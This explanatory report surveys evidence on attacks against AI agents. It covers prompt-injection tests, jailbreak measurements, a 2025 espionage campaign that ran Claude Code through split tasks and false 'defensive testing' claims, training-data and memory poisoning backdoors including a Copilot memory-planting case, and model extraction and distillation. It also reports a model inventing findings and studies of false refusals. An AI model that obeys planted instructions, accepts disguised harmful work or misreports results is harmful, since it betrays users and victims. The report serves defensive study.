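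The likely cause is repetition. Once a generator finds a trick that works, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished, it gets the most reward by using that trick everywhere. Both generators are also rewarded for variety, but they can get that reward just by changing the wording. He and colleagues used a language model to identify the strategy behind each text and measured how well the known strategies explained a set of unfamiliar attacks. For both generators, this measure stopped improving early in training.

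The team's own generator receives an extra reward for successful attacks that use a new strategy. It produced the largest collection and the most robust models in all four settings, so quantity itself does no harm. Variety may not explain the whole improvement, because the collections also differed in size and in how the team sampled from them.

Some of this robustness came with a loss of useful work. Supervised training on RL-Hammer's attacks cut the share of ordinary tasks that Llama completed from 40.2% to 15.5%. The team's full method avoided this loss by also teaching the model to check whether each planned action served the user's request. Adaptive attackers then succeeded in at most 10% of the 40 cases on the three models tested. However, those attackers used a model with four billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Gemini 4 Argon was a much better attacker than its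 predecessors, so a well-equipped opponent may succeed far more than 10% of the time.

### From test results to deployed products

An attack success rate measured in a laboratory can show which of two models is more robust when both face the same tasks, attacker and number of attempts. The probability that a company will suffer an attack also depends on how many people try, what the agent is allowed to do and which other safeguards surround it, so the laboratory rate can't be read as that probability.

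Some test conditions make attacks easier than they would be in practice. Kurakin and colleagues switched off the safeguards that Google places around its models. In a separate test, they left the safeguards on for Gemini 3.6 Flash, and a weaker attacker with 25 attempts succeeded in 6 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios. Adaptive attackers in the laboratory can also see what the agent did after each attempt, while someone who emails the wholesaler might see only the reply, if there is one. A determined attacker could get around this by setting up a similar assistant with the same model and practising on it.

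Other conditions make products look safer than they are. With zero successes in 129 scenarios, the true success rate could still be as high as about 2.3% at 95% confidence, and that limit holds only if the scenarios are a fair sample of the attacks the product will face. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a test whose scenarios were not a fair sample. Anthropic had commissioned an outside test of a mode in which its coding agent, Claude Code, works without asking for approval at each step. The testers ran 72 scenarios ten times each and recorded an attack success rate of 0.00%. The security researcher Johann Rehberger then designed an attack that never told the model to do anything harmful, and it worked in roughly 60 to 80% of a small number of attempts.

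## Experiments on jailbreaking

Some language models have become much harder to jailbreak, but skilled testers with enough time still succeed. By late 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) had found universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of harmful request, for every system it had tested. According to UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, an expert needed 10 minutes to jailbreak one leading system and more than 7 hours to jailbreak another released six months later.

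### How jailbreaking differs from prompt injection

A jailbreak is usually a request from the user that breaks a rule set by the model's developer. If Ines asks the wholesaler's assistant to write a fake bank email that collects customers' passwords, the assistant should refuse, even though the instruction comes from its user. Perfectly separating instructions from data would stop an instruction planted in an email, but not this request.

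Direct prompt injection can be hard to distinguish from jailbreaking, because the user is the attacker in both. *Agentic AI Security* (Chhabra, Datta et al., 2025) puts the two in one category, and OWASP treats jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) instead reports one test of jailbreaks and another of users' attempts to override higher-ranking instructions from the system or the application's developer.

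If Ines talks the assistant into offering a 30% discount when the wholesaler's instructions forbid discounts above 10%, that is direct injection. The wholesaler set that rule, and another company could set a different one. The model's developer set the rule against the fake bank email, and it applies whichever company runs the assistant. GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.99% of attempts to override higher-ranking instructions. On a fixed set of jailbreaks, it refused 91.5% to 98.3%, depending on the subject. The two tests used different attacks, so these figures don't establish that jailbreaks are harder to stop.

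### Why there is no exact rule to test against

A 10% discount limit is a business rule that a programmer can enforce in the ordering system. A tester can confirm that the system accepts 10% and rejects 11%. If a customer finds a way around the limit, the programmer can add the missing check.

Jailbreaking is like evading a spam filter, because neither the filter nor the model has an exact definition of what to block. The model's task is harder in one respect, because whether a request is harmful can depend on who is asking and why, which the text may not show.

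OpenAI's Daybreak Blue programme gives vetted security specialists fewer restrictions. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra completed 2.4% of tasks that involved writing a proof-of-concept exploit, which shows that a vulnerability can be used in an attack. With Daybreak Blue access, it completed 92%. Defenders need these exploits to decide which flaws to fix first, but criminals could use them to break in.

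Test designers also disagree about how a model should respond to a clearly harmful request. OpenAI accepts any response whose content and actions comply with its policies, which can include a safe alternative. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026), which gives agents a tool for refusing, uses a language model to judge their behaviour. Its instructions to the judge require an agent to refuse a harmful task immediately rather than complete it in a safer way. An agent that offered a safe alternative could pass OpenAI's test and fail this one.

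### What changes when the model has tools

A chatbot that fails to refuse a harmful request produces text that someone still has to use, but an agent may carry out the harmful act itself, for instance by sending a fake bank email to every customer in the database. Kim and colleagues treat jailbreaking as an existing risk of language models that an agent's autonomy and access make more damaging.

Tools also make refusals harder to measure. A chatbot may reply that it can't send email, which looks like a refusal but only means that it lacks the tool. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026), which compares models with and without tools, counts a response as a refusal only if the model declines because the request is harmful or forbidden, so asking for access to a missing tool doesn't count.

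An attacker can also split a harmful task into steps that each look ordinary. OpenAI's threat model for GPT-6 Astra includes users who combine permissible steps across sessions, accounts and tools. A model given only one of those steps may have no reason to refuse it. So OpenAI also looks for patterns in an account's activity, such as repeated attempts to chain exploits.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

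A real attack used this kind of splitting. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that used the coding agent Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic detected the operation in mid-September 2025, confirmed that a handful of the intrusions succeeded, and attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group.

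The operators chose the targets and built software that divided each attack into small technical tasks that looked legitimate on their own. They also claimed to work for security firms and told Claude that it was helping with defensive testing. Both methods hid the context that would have shown the work was harmful.

Anthropic estimates that Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work in the operation, from mapping networks to sorting stolen data. According to Anthropic's shorter summary, people stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points in each campaign. The operation relied mostly on standard open-source security tools. In Anthropic's example of an intrusion, jailbreaking let the attackers use Claude to work quickly, but they got into the victim's system through a classic vulnerability, server-side request forgery (SSRF).

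Claude also overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting credentials that did not work, so the attackers had to check its results. The sustained activity eventually triggered detection, and over the following ten days Anthropic banned the accounts it identified. Claude's refusals had not stopped the campaign, and monitoring caught it only after some intrusions had succeeded.

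The case is evidence that jailbreaking a deployed agent can lead to real break-ins. However, Anthropic could observe only the use of its own model and names no victims, so outsiders cannot check its estimate of Claude's share of the work. Anthropic also does not report how many requests Claude refused, so the case provides no success rate to compare with laboratory tests.

### Tests of refusal in agents

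AgentHarm, an early benchmark that Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues published in October 2024, contains 110 malicious tasks, including fraud and harassment. It measures whether an agent refuses the tasks and whether a jailbroken agent can still complete them. Leading models of the time often complied without any jailbreak. The tasks are openly malicious, so AgentHarm does not test the disguised requests that attackers used in the espionage campaign.

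In newer benchmarks, whether the agent should act depends on context. *AgentBoundary* (2026) builds groups of four related tasks with the same tools and workflow, and varies the facts that make an action authorised or forbidden. For the wholesaler, one version might ask the assistant to send a customer's records to that customer's accountant, and another might ask it to send them to a competitor. An agent that completes the first task and refuses the second has made the right distinction. One that completes neither may be too cautious or unable to do the work, and comparing its results across related tasks helps show which. The benchmark also examines the agent's steps and the final state of the simulated system, because an agent can end with a refusal after it has already sent the records.

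*BLINDSPOT* (2026) applies a similar test to long tasks, checking for both unsafe actions and unnecessary refusals. Fixed checks decide whether a refusal was right when a written policy or permission settles the question. A language model judges the remaining cases, so some scores depend on that model's judgment of when a refusal is justified.

OpenAI's agent tests also score both actions and final answers. They use difficult conversations from real use. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra avoids harmful actions more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. For cyberattacks, OpenAI builds simulated environments from records of real activity, which it considers much more realistic than its earlier invented ones. Even a realistic test can miss an attack split across sessions if it presents only one session at a time.

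### How much effort a jailbreak takes

The simplest measure of a safeguard is the share of known attacks that it stops. OpenAI's fixed set gives these refusal rates:

| Subject | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 5.8% | 97.3% | 85.8% | 73.8% |
| Biology, severe | 10.3% | 98.2% | 81.3% | 73.0% |
| Violence, moderate | 21.6% | 94.7% | 89.5% | 77.0% |
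| Violence, severe | 48.3% | 98.3% | 90.5% | 89.3% |
| Cyberattacks | 59.0% | 91.5% | 79.8% | 87.5% |

The improvement comes partly from how OpenAI chose the attacks. Attacker models wrote them specifically to defeat earlier GPT models, so those models were bound to do badly. Half of the attacks came from an attacker model that OpenAI had not used to produce training data, which makes it less likely that Astra had just learned to recognise them. The tests leave out the filters and monitors that surround the model in OpenAI's products.

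OpenAI also tests its models against adaptive attackers over several turns of conversation. A model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of the attempts the attacker is allowed. Astra did better than earlier models on this test too.

UK AISI instead measures the time an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak that extracts answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. The increase from 10 minutes to more than 7 hours comes from tests on biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended subjects. The expert used a publicly known weakness in the shorter test, while the longer one required a new attack. A published jailbreak can therefore save later attackers most of the work until the developer blocks it.

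Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on UK AISI's tests, reports that jailbreaking a model took about 5 hours for biological misuse but only 10 minutes for other harmful requests. He also reports that models with downloadable parameters were 15 times easier to break than closed ones. Users of such models can easily remove the refusal training and switch off any separate monitor, and the developer cannot fix copies already downloaded.

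How long an expert takes to jailbreak a model depends on the expert's skill and access. OpenAI gave UK AISI unreleased prototypes of its biological safeguards, model versions with some guardrails removed, and access to its safety monitors' reasoning. Few attackers would have such help, and UK AISI expects a novice to need far longer than its experts. A successful jailbreak also doesn't show that the model's answers are correct or that a novice could use them.

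As with prompt injection, more capable models are not automatically more robust. UK AISI compared scores on a science test with robustness in a public competition to attack agents, and found that capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness. It attributed the differences mainly to how much effort companies put into their defences.

One part of OpenAI's automated search for jailbreaks used an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours just to run the model under test. The search found new jailbreaks that got the model to help with exploits, and OpenAI added defences against them. Four outside companies then found no jailbreaks that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. This is stronger evidence than the fixed test, but OpenAI still expects some universal jailbreaks to exist for any model of this kind.

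### False refusals and other costs

Stronger safeguards can also block harmless requests. OpenAI reports that in its general tests, Astra handled harmful requests more safely than earlier models and refused fewer harmless ones. In the biology tests, it handled more of the dangerous requests safely than GPT-5.6 Sol, but false refusals doubled from 1.1% to 2.2%.

SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found a larger trade-off when it tested the models with their surrounding safeguards:

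| SecureBio's biology test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Requests it should refuse: share refused | 66.2% | 82.9% |
| Harmless requests: share refused | 1.0% | 4.7% |

False refusals can matter even at these rates, because most users have no harmful purpose. If one request in a thousand were harmful, a 4.7% false refusal rate would mean refusing about 47 harmless requests for every harmful one received. Ordinary biology questions may well trigger fewer refusals than the test questions did.

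False refusals also make models harder to compare. GPT-6 Luna refused more of the cyberattack jailbreaks than the more capable GPT-6 Sol, but OpenAI warns that some of Luna's higher scores may reflect a tendency to refuse legitimate requests too.

A false alarm from a safety check can interrupt an agent's work. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warns that its safety checks may slow, pause or stop legitimate tasks, including long-running ones with no obvious connection to security. The checks also use computing power, and OpenAI says the one that watches Astra's tool use for unauthorised actions uses a significant amount.

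Programmes such as Daybreak Blue reduce false refusals by verifying users, so the safeguard depends partly on the security of those users' accounts. An attacker who took over a verified user's account could get help that the model would refuse other users, without jailbreaking it. OpenAI lists compromised accounts as a risk and requires individual members to turn on extra account protection.

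## Experiments on poisoned training data, retrieval and memory

In laboratory tests, an outsider who controls a single document can often get an agent to save a false memory and act on it in a later session. A very small amount of poisoned training data can plant a hidden behaviour in a model, but the best-known experiment only made models produce gibberish. Getting an agent to run an attacker's commands reliably has taken far more poisoned data.

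Ordinary prompt injection requires the attacker's text to be in the context each time, but poisoning has to succeed only once because the planted content stays in the model, the document store or the agent's memory.

### Who can plant content, and where

An attacker can poison training data by publishing text that a model developer later collects, or by supplying examples for fine-tuning. The poisoning affects everyone who uses the model and lasts as long as the model does, unless later training removes it.

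A document store contains files that employees upload or that software collects. An attacker needs either permission to add a file or an employee who adds it for them. For example, a buyer at the wholesaler might upload a supplier's price list. Until somebody deletes the file, it can affect everyone whose question causes the system to retrieve it.

An agent's memory often belongs to one user. To poison it, an attacker needs the agent to read a document, email or web page and save something from it. The saved entry lasts until the user or the agent deletes or replaces it.

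Kim and colleagues attribute both memory poisoning and model poisoning to an attacker with inside access. Experiments on pretraining assume only that text the attacker puts on the public web ends up in the training set.

### A near-constant number of documents

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge collection of text, much of it from the web. Earlier studies assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed percentage of this text. Under that assumption, poisoning a larger model would require more documents, because larger models learn from more text.

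Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a collaboration between Anthropic, UK AISI and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text.

The documents were meant to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Here, the trigger made the model produce gibberish. The researchers measured this by perplexity, which is higher when a text's tokens are less predictable, and counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack.

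The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The attack worked on the largest model even though that model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

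The team found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to refuse harmful requests, with a backdoor that made it comply when a trigger was present. The backdoor's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the team increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

The pretraining experiment makes the attack easier than it would be in practice, because the researchers put the documents into the training set themselves. Anthropic argues in its summary of the study that an attacker's main difficulty is getting content into the training set. Someone who could guarantee that one web page would be included could make that page longer. Anthropic also says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviours.

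Souly and colleagues measured the gibberish backdoor straight after pretraining. Commercial models also go through post-training, which turns them into assistants and might remove a backdoor. In a separate test, the team gave models a backdoor that switched their output from English to German, and further training on clean text gradually weakened it.

### From gibberish to commands

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more dangerous backdoor, which made a command-line agent download and run an attacker's script. They trained models of three sizes on 100 billion tokens each, of which 0.1% were poisoned, and then post-trained them to act as agents using only clean data.

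The team compared two kinds of trigger. One was a rare string that an attacker would have to plant in something the agent reads. The other was ordinary text that occurs naturally in the intended victim's own requests. The table gives the share of test prompts on which the finished agent produced the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts:

| Model size (parameters) | Ordinary trigger | Planted rare string |
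|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Counting an attack as successful if any of 32 attempts succeeds favours the attacker. Hu and colleagues justify this by arguing that a deployed agent would encounter the trigger many times, which is more plausible if the trigger is ordinary text than if it is a planted string.

Poisoning 0.1% of the training data also takes a lot of text, roughly 500,000 documents of the kind the team used. Someone who can edit popular sources may be able to supply that much. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, or about 0.27% of one widely used training set.

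In a single training run with only 2,500 documents, the 4-billion-parameter agent produced the command on 1.4% of prompts containing the rare string. Those documents held about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the amount that reliably produced gibberish in the earlier study. The earlier finding that 250 documents are enough therefore does not apply to every behaviour an attacker might want.

The attack succeeded more often on larger models, which suggests that much larger commercial models may be more vulnerable, although results from three small models can't show how far the trend continues. Ordinary testing would not have revealed the backdoor. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for a clean one, and the poisoned agents almost never produced the command without the trigger.

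Clean post-training barely affected the strongest backdoor, which had a success rate of 92.0% after the first stage and 92.7% after the last. But clean training did deactivate a backdoor in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026). That backdoor was planted during fine-tuning by poisoning 90 of 4,500 refusal examples (2%), and it succeeded on more than 90% of prompts with the trigger. It stopped working after later training on clean preferences, in which a model learns which of two answers people prefer.

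Both teams took their preference data from the same Anthropic dataset on helpful and harmless answers. One possible explanation is that this dataset teaches models about refusals, which the second backdoor had altered, but contains little about running commands. If so, clean training removes a backdoor only when it covers the behaviour the backdoor changed, and a developer who has not found the backdoor cannot know which behaviour that is.

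### When clean data strengthens the poison

In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found cases in which diluting poisoned data with clean data made the poison work.

In the main experiment, a model told to answer only in German produced lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The lists contained no German, but they could still pass on the habit, because a model can pick up traits from another copy's output even when that output seems unrelated to them. A fresh copy fine-tuned on 5,000 of these lists never answered in German. When the training data also included 100,000 ordinary lists made for other users, the copy answered in German to 72.0% of the prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

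The likely reason is that the poisoned examples alone leave the cause ambiguous. The number task and the name Michael always occur together, so training can link German to either, and it tends to choose the task. The clean lists contain the same task without German, which leaves the name as the explanation. Clarke and colleagues express this in a simple statistical model:

L = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q·n꜀))

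L is the share of the trait that appears when the trigger is present, nₚ and n꜀ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q is how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With the team's illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, the formula gives an L of 3% for 5,000 poisoned examples alone and 76% after adding 100,000 closely matching clean ones.

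The team chose the formula's constants for illustration, so the closeness of 76% to the measured 72% is not evidence for the formula. The formula also does not explain why another model, Gemma-3-4b, learned the habit from about 50,000 poisoned examples without any clean data.

A more worrying version used training examples in which a model games the grading of a task when instructed to. After training on these examples alone, the model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 6.7% of the time under that instruction, up from 4.3% before training. When four-fifths of the examples were clean, the rate rose to 15.7%. With a normal instruction, the rate stayed at about 4.5%, so tests with only normal instructions would have missed the change.

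A developer who checks a supplier's batch of examples separately could therefore find nothing wrong and still create a backdoor by mixing the batch with other data. But the effect depends on the mixture. Replacing all the clean number lists with general instruction data eliminated it, and Clarke and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which clean data weakened the poison. In their own language-model tests, they fine-tuned two small models on data they had constructed, and they did not test pretraining.

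### Poisoned document stores

An attacker can poison a document store without influencing training, but has to get a document into the store, and the search has to select it. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) says that earlier experiments on poisoned retrieval collections assume the attacker can add text directly to them. These experiments include *AgentPoison*, a 2024 study of attacks on agents' knowledge bases and memories.

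That assumption is reasonable for a public wiki but less so for the wholesaler's contracts. A success rate from such an experiment applies only once the document is in place. Estimating the risk to the wholesaler also requires knowing the chance that an employee uploads a hostile file, which depends on the company's procedures.

### How a document gets into memory

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes four ways agents write long-term memory. An agent may save something because it reads an instruction to do so, or because its system prompt contains a general rule to save useful information. It may also summarise a long conversation when the context fills up or the session ends. Some agents turn a completed task into a reusable procedure.

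All four can let in an outsider's text. Procedures, the last of the four, are the most troubling because they determine what the agent does, and a self-improving agent may revise them after each use. If a harmful step causes no error, the agent treats it as proven and may build later steps on it.

Dash and colleagues tested attacks on two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes. The attacker knew nothing about the model, could not read or change the memory directly, and could only plant content in material the agent would process. On average, 50.46% of attacks got the intended content into memory, and the agents later retrieved 41.05% of the saved entries. Multiplying the two averages suggests that roughly one attack in five reached a later session. Agents that wrote and loaded memories more freely were easier to poison.

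Pulipaka and colleagues also tested whether an agent acts on a poisoned memory. Their attack succeeds only if the agent saves the false memory, a later session retrieves it, and the model uses it. The researchers tried 700 combinations of documents and false memories. Some memories were meant to change the assistant's opinions or manner, and others its later actions, such as where it sends files. The table shows results for models that write their own memories, with the last column limited to later tasks on a related subject:

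| Model | Saved a memory meant to change behaviour in conversation | Saved a memory meant to change actions | Acted on the second kind once retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 91.5% | 79% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 97.0% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2% | 88.5% | 80% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 81.0% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 67.0% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 6.5% | 60% |

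The paper's headline range of 60–89% comes from the last column, which leaves out attacks that failed at an earlier stage. Over all three stages, the attacks changed conversational behaviour on related tasks in 41.0% to 73.9% of cases and actions in 3.0% to 66.0%. The stages have to be combined because a model's results can differ between them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often acted on poisoned memories it had retrieved, but it rarely saved one meant to change its actions.

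The subject of the later task mattered even more. On unrelated tasks, the full attack changed conversational behaviour at most 1% of the time and actions at most 5%. Half of the test tasks were related to the planted memory, whereas a real user may make few related requests. But an attacker can choose a subject that is bound to come up, such as invoices at a wholesaler.

The planted text was also unusually well designed. The researchers had one language model write it and another explain why each failed attempt had not produced a memory. They repeated this until the text worked across many documents. A simpler attack from earlier work got GPT-5.5 to save only 4.2% of the conversational memories and 2.5% of those meant to change actions.

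Product design also matters, since GPT-5.5 saved fewer false memories when the researchers gave it a memory system in the style of Claude's or Gemini's. When they tested attacks on live products, 24 of 25 worked on ChatGPT and Claude each, and 22 of 25 worked on Kimi. The researchers chose attacks that had already succeeded in the laboratory, so these figures confirm that the attacks transfer to real products but do not measure how often a new attack would work.

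### The Microsoft 365 Copilot case

Microsoft 365 Copilot, a commercial assistant for office work, had the same weakness. Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*, by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, describes an attack that began with an apparently ordinary biography of Albert Einstein.

The user uploaded the document and asked for a summary. Copilot provided one and asked whether it had been helpful. Instructions hidden in the biography made Copilot save a new memory whether the user answered yes or no. The only sign was a small notice that memory had been updated. Whenever the user entered a password or code in later conversations, the saved memory made Copilot display a page that sent it to an outside server.

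Chang and colleagues use the case to show a gap in defences that track where text comes from. Such a defence can restrict what Copilot does while it reads an untrusted document. In a later conversation, the document is no longer in the context, and the rule comes from Copilot's own memory, which the system may treat as trusted guidance. Deleting the biography would not have helped, because the rule was already in memory. Chang and colleagues conclude that a system also needs controls on what the agent writes to memory and how it reuses what is stored there.

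Rehberger demonstrated the attack and reported it to Microsoft, which shows that it was possible but not how often it would succeed. Microsoft said it fixed the memory flaw in December 2025 and the route for leaking data in March 2026. Rehberger thinks the memory fix probably consists of further model training and filtering of incoming content, which would make such attacks harder but not impossible.

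The public record listed by GCVE, a vulnerability database, describes a command injection that discloses information. The description does not mention memory, so someone relying on it would not learn that the effect could outlast the conversation.

### What a clean reinstall removes

After an ordinary compromise, a company may erase and reinstall the affected software. This works well against a malicious package if the new copy is clean. It works less well against stored cross-site scripting, because the script stays in the site's database. However, a repaired site can make every stored script harmless, including any that nobody has found.

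Poisoned agents are harder to repair in this way:

| What the attacker planted | Effect of a clean reinstall | What else is needed |
|---|---|---|
| Script in a website's database | The script remains, but a repaired site displays it as text | Delete the entry and end any sessions it may have used |
| Malicious code in a software package | Removes the code if the new version is clean | Replace any credentials the code could read, and look for changes it made |
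| Poisoned training data | Brings back the same model with the same backdoor | Change to a model trained without the poison, or retrain and test for the behaviour |
| Poisoned document in a store | The document remains | Delete the document, its entry in the search index, and any notes based on it |
| Poisoned memory | The memory remains if it is stored with the user's account or data | Find and delete the entry, or reset the whole memory |

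Changing a password can end a session hijacking, but it does not remove a planted memory. The United Nations University describes a separate flaw in the consumer version of Copilot, which Microsoft patched in August 2026. Memories that attackers planted through the flaw survived password changes, sign-outs and moves to a new device. Users had to review and reset the memory themselves.

A poisoned memory entry can be difficult to find. Dash and colleagues report that current agents have no robust way to record where a memory came from. According to Embrace The Red, Microsoft's documentation stated in April 2026 that changes to Copilot's memory did not appear in its audit logs, although the feature was on by default. A company that can't identify the planted memory may have to erase useful ones along with it. Restoring a backup would save some of them, but only if the company can tell when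 the poisoned entry was added.

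## Evidence on model extraction and leaked instructions

Anyone who can query a language model can try to train another model on its answers. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI accused competitors of doing this through thousands of accounts, but outsiders cannot check most of the evidence. Stealing a model's parameters is much harder, and the best-known attack on commercial language models recovered only their last layer. Companies that build agents on rented models worry instead that the agent may reveal its hidden instructions.

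### What an attacker can take

Poisoning changes a model or an agent. Extraction leaves it unchanged and takes a copy of something:

| Target | What the attacker ends up with | Nearest classic relative |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | Some or all of the numbers that make up the model | Reverse engineering a program |
| Abilities | A second model trained on the first one's answers | Building a rival product by studying how the original behaves |
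| Memorised training data | Passages the model learned word for word, possibly with personal details | Scraping a database |
| Hidden context | The system prompt, tool descriptions and other text that the model reads but the user does not see | Reading a leaked configuration file |

Leaks of memorised data can harm the people who wrote it or appear in it, as well as the provider. The wholesaler rents its model, so it mainly has to worry about leaks of the hidden context.

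### Early experiments

Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, copied simple models hosted by Amazon and another company, BigML. The easiest type to copy was logistic regression, which multiplies each input x by a weight w, adds a constant b and converts the total into a probability p:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

An attacker who chooses the inputs and sees the exact probability gets one equation per query. A model with 20 inputs has 21 unknowns, so 21 well-chosen queries reveal all of them. Extracting a larger model of the same family, which recognised handwritten digits on Amazon's service, took 650 queries and just over a minute. Hiding the probabilities increased the number of queries needed but did not stop the attacks.

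Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) used related algebra on commercial language models in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*. In its last step, a language model multiplies an internal vector h by a matrix W to give every token in its vocabulary a score:

z = Wh

The vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, but h may contain only one or two thousand numbers. The lists of scores can therefore vary in only that many independent directions. The team collected enough lists to count these directions, which gave the length of h, known as the model's width. The same lists also determine W, apart from an unknown change of coordinates.

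The team recovered this layer from two small OpenAI models, with widths of 1,024 and 2,048, for less than $20. They also found the width of the larger GPT-3.5-turbo and estimated that recovering its whole last layer would cost under $2,000. The attack did not reveal the earlier layers, which perform most of the model's computation. It depended on an interface that showed customers some of the scores and let them adjust the scores of chosen tokens. OpenAI and Google both changed their interfaces to make the attack harder.

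Memorised training data has leaked too. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) spent about $200 on queries to ChatGPT and recovered more than 10,000 passages of its training data word for word. The model rarely repeated such text in normal conversation, so ordinary testing would have missed the problem.

### Copying a model through its answers

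Providers can withhold scores but must still return the answers customers pay for. Training a weaker model on a stronger one's outputs is called distillation. AI companies routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions, but they object when competitors distill those models without permission.

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of distilling Claude. None of them had responded publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. In June, Anthropic made a larger accusation against Alibaba in a letter to two US senators, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026). OpenAI reported a distillation attack in September, and *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used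 in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) gives OpenAI's figures.

| Accuser and date | Company named | Accounts | Requests | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February | DeepSeek | About 24,000 for all three companies | Over 150,000 | None at publication |
| Anthropic, February | Moonshot AI | See above | Over 3.4 million | None at publication |
| Anthropic, February | MiniMax | See above | Over 13 million | None at publication |
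| Anthropic, June | Alibaba | Almost 25,000 | Over 28.8 million, 22 April to 5 June | No immediate reply |
| OpenAI, September | Moonshot AI, for a "core cluster" of the activity | 4,000 users, later 15,000 | 16,000 on 24 and 25 July | Johnson had asked for comment |

Google also reported an increase in such attacks in the last quarter of 2025 but did not name anyone, according to Built In's *America's Biggest AI Players Are Teaming Up to Block Chinese Model Theft*.

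The alleged campaigns concentrated on the skills that agents need. In February, Anthropic listed agentic reasoning, tool use and coding as the main targets, and *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026) gives a similar list for June. DeepSeek allegedly also had Claude grade other answers against set criteria, producing scores that can serve as rewards in reinforcement learning. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's alleged campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours.

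In September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI made broader accusations in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They named the same four companies plus StepFun and Z.AI, and alleged that copying is the core of these companies' development strategy. At least one detail is wrong. The agencies list Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models they say DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic released it at the end of September 2025.

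All these accusers have an interest in the matter. Anthropic and OpenAI compete with the companies they name, and Anthropic uses the campaigns to argue for restrictions on chip exports to China. Anthropic describes its evidence, which includes IP addresses, payment patterns and request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Johnson notes that OpenAI cited no technical evidence for naming Moonshot and declined to share more "for security reasons".

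The main published rebuttal comes from Tian Feng, a former research dean at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, rather than from an accused company. He told Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, that distillation is common across the industry and that the accusations are meant to hold back Chinese AI. Anthropic agrees that the technique is common, so Tian's point doesn't address the more specific charge that the companies used fraudulent accounts to get around Anthropic's ban on commercial use from China.

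Even if the attributions are right, the number of requests differs from the number of training examples. Anthropic says the companies reached Claude through proxy services, which resell access and mix distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests. The NSA, CISA and FBI also say that MiniMax used Anthropic's coding agent for its own software development, which may break Anthropic's terms without copying the model. The counts also can't show how much any model improved. Measuring that would require training the same model with and without the collected answers.

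### What agents reveal about their methods

A chatbot's answer may show only the result of its work, but an agent also produces a long series of tool requests, checks and corrections. Another model can learn how to do the task from this series.

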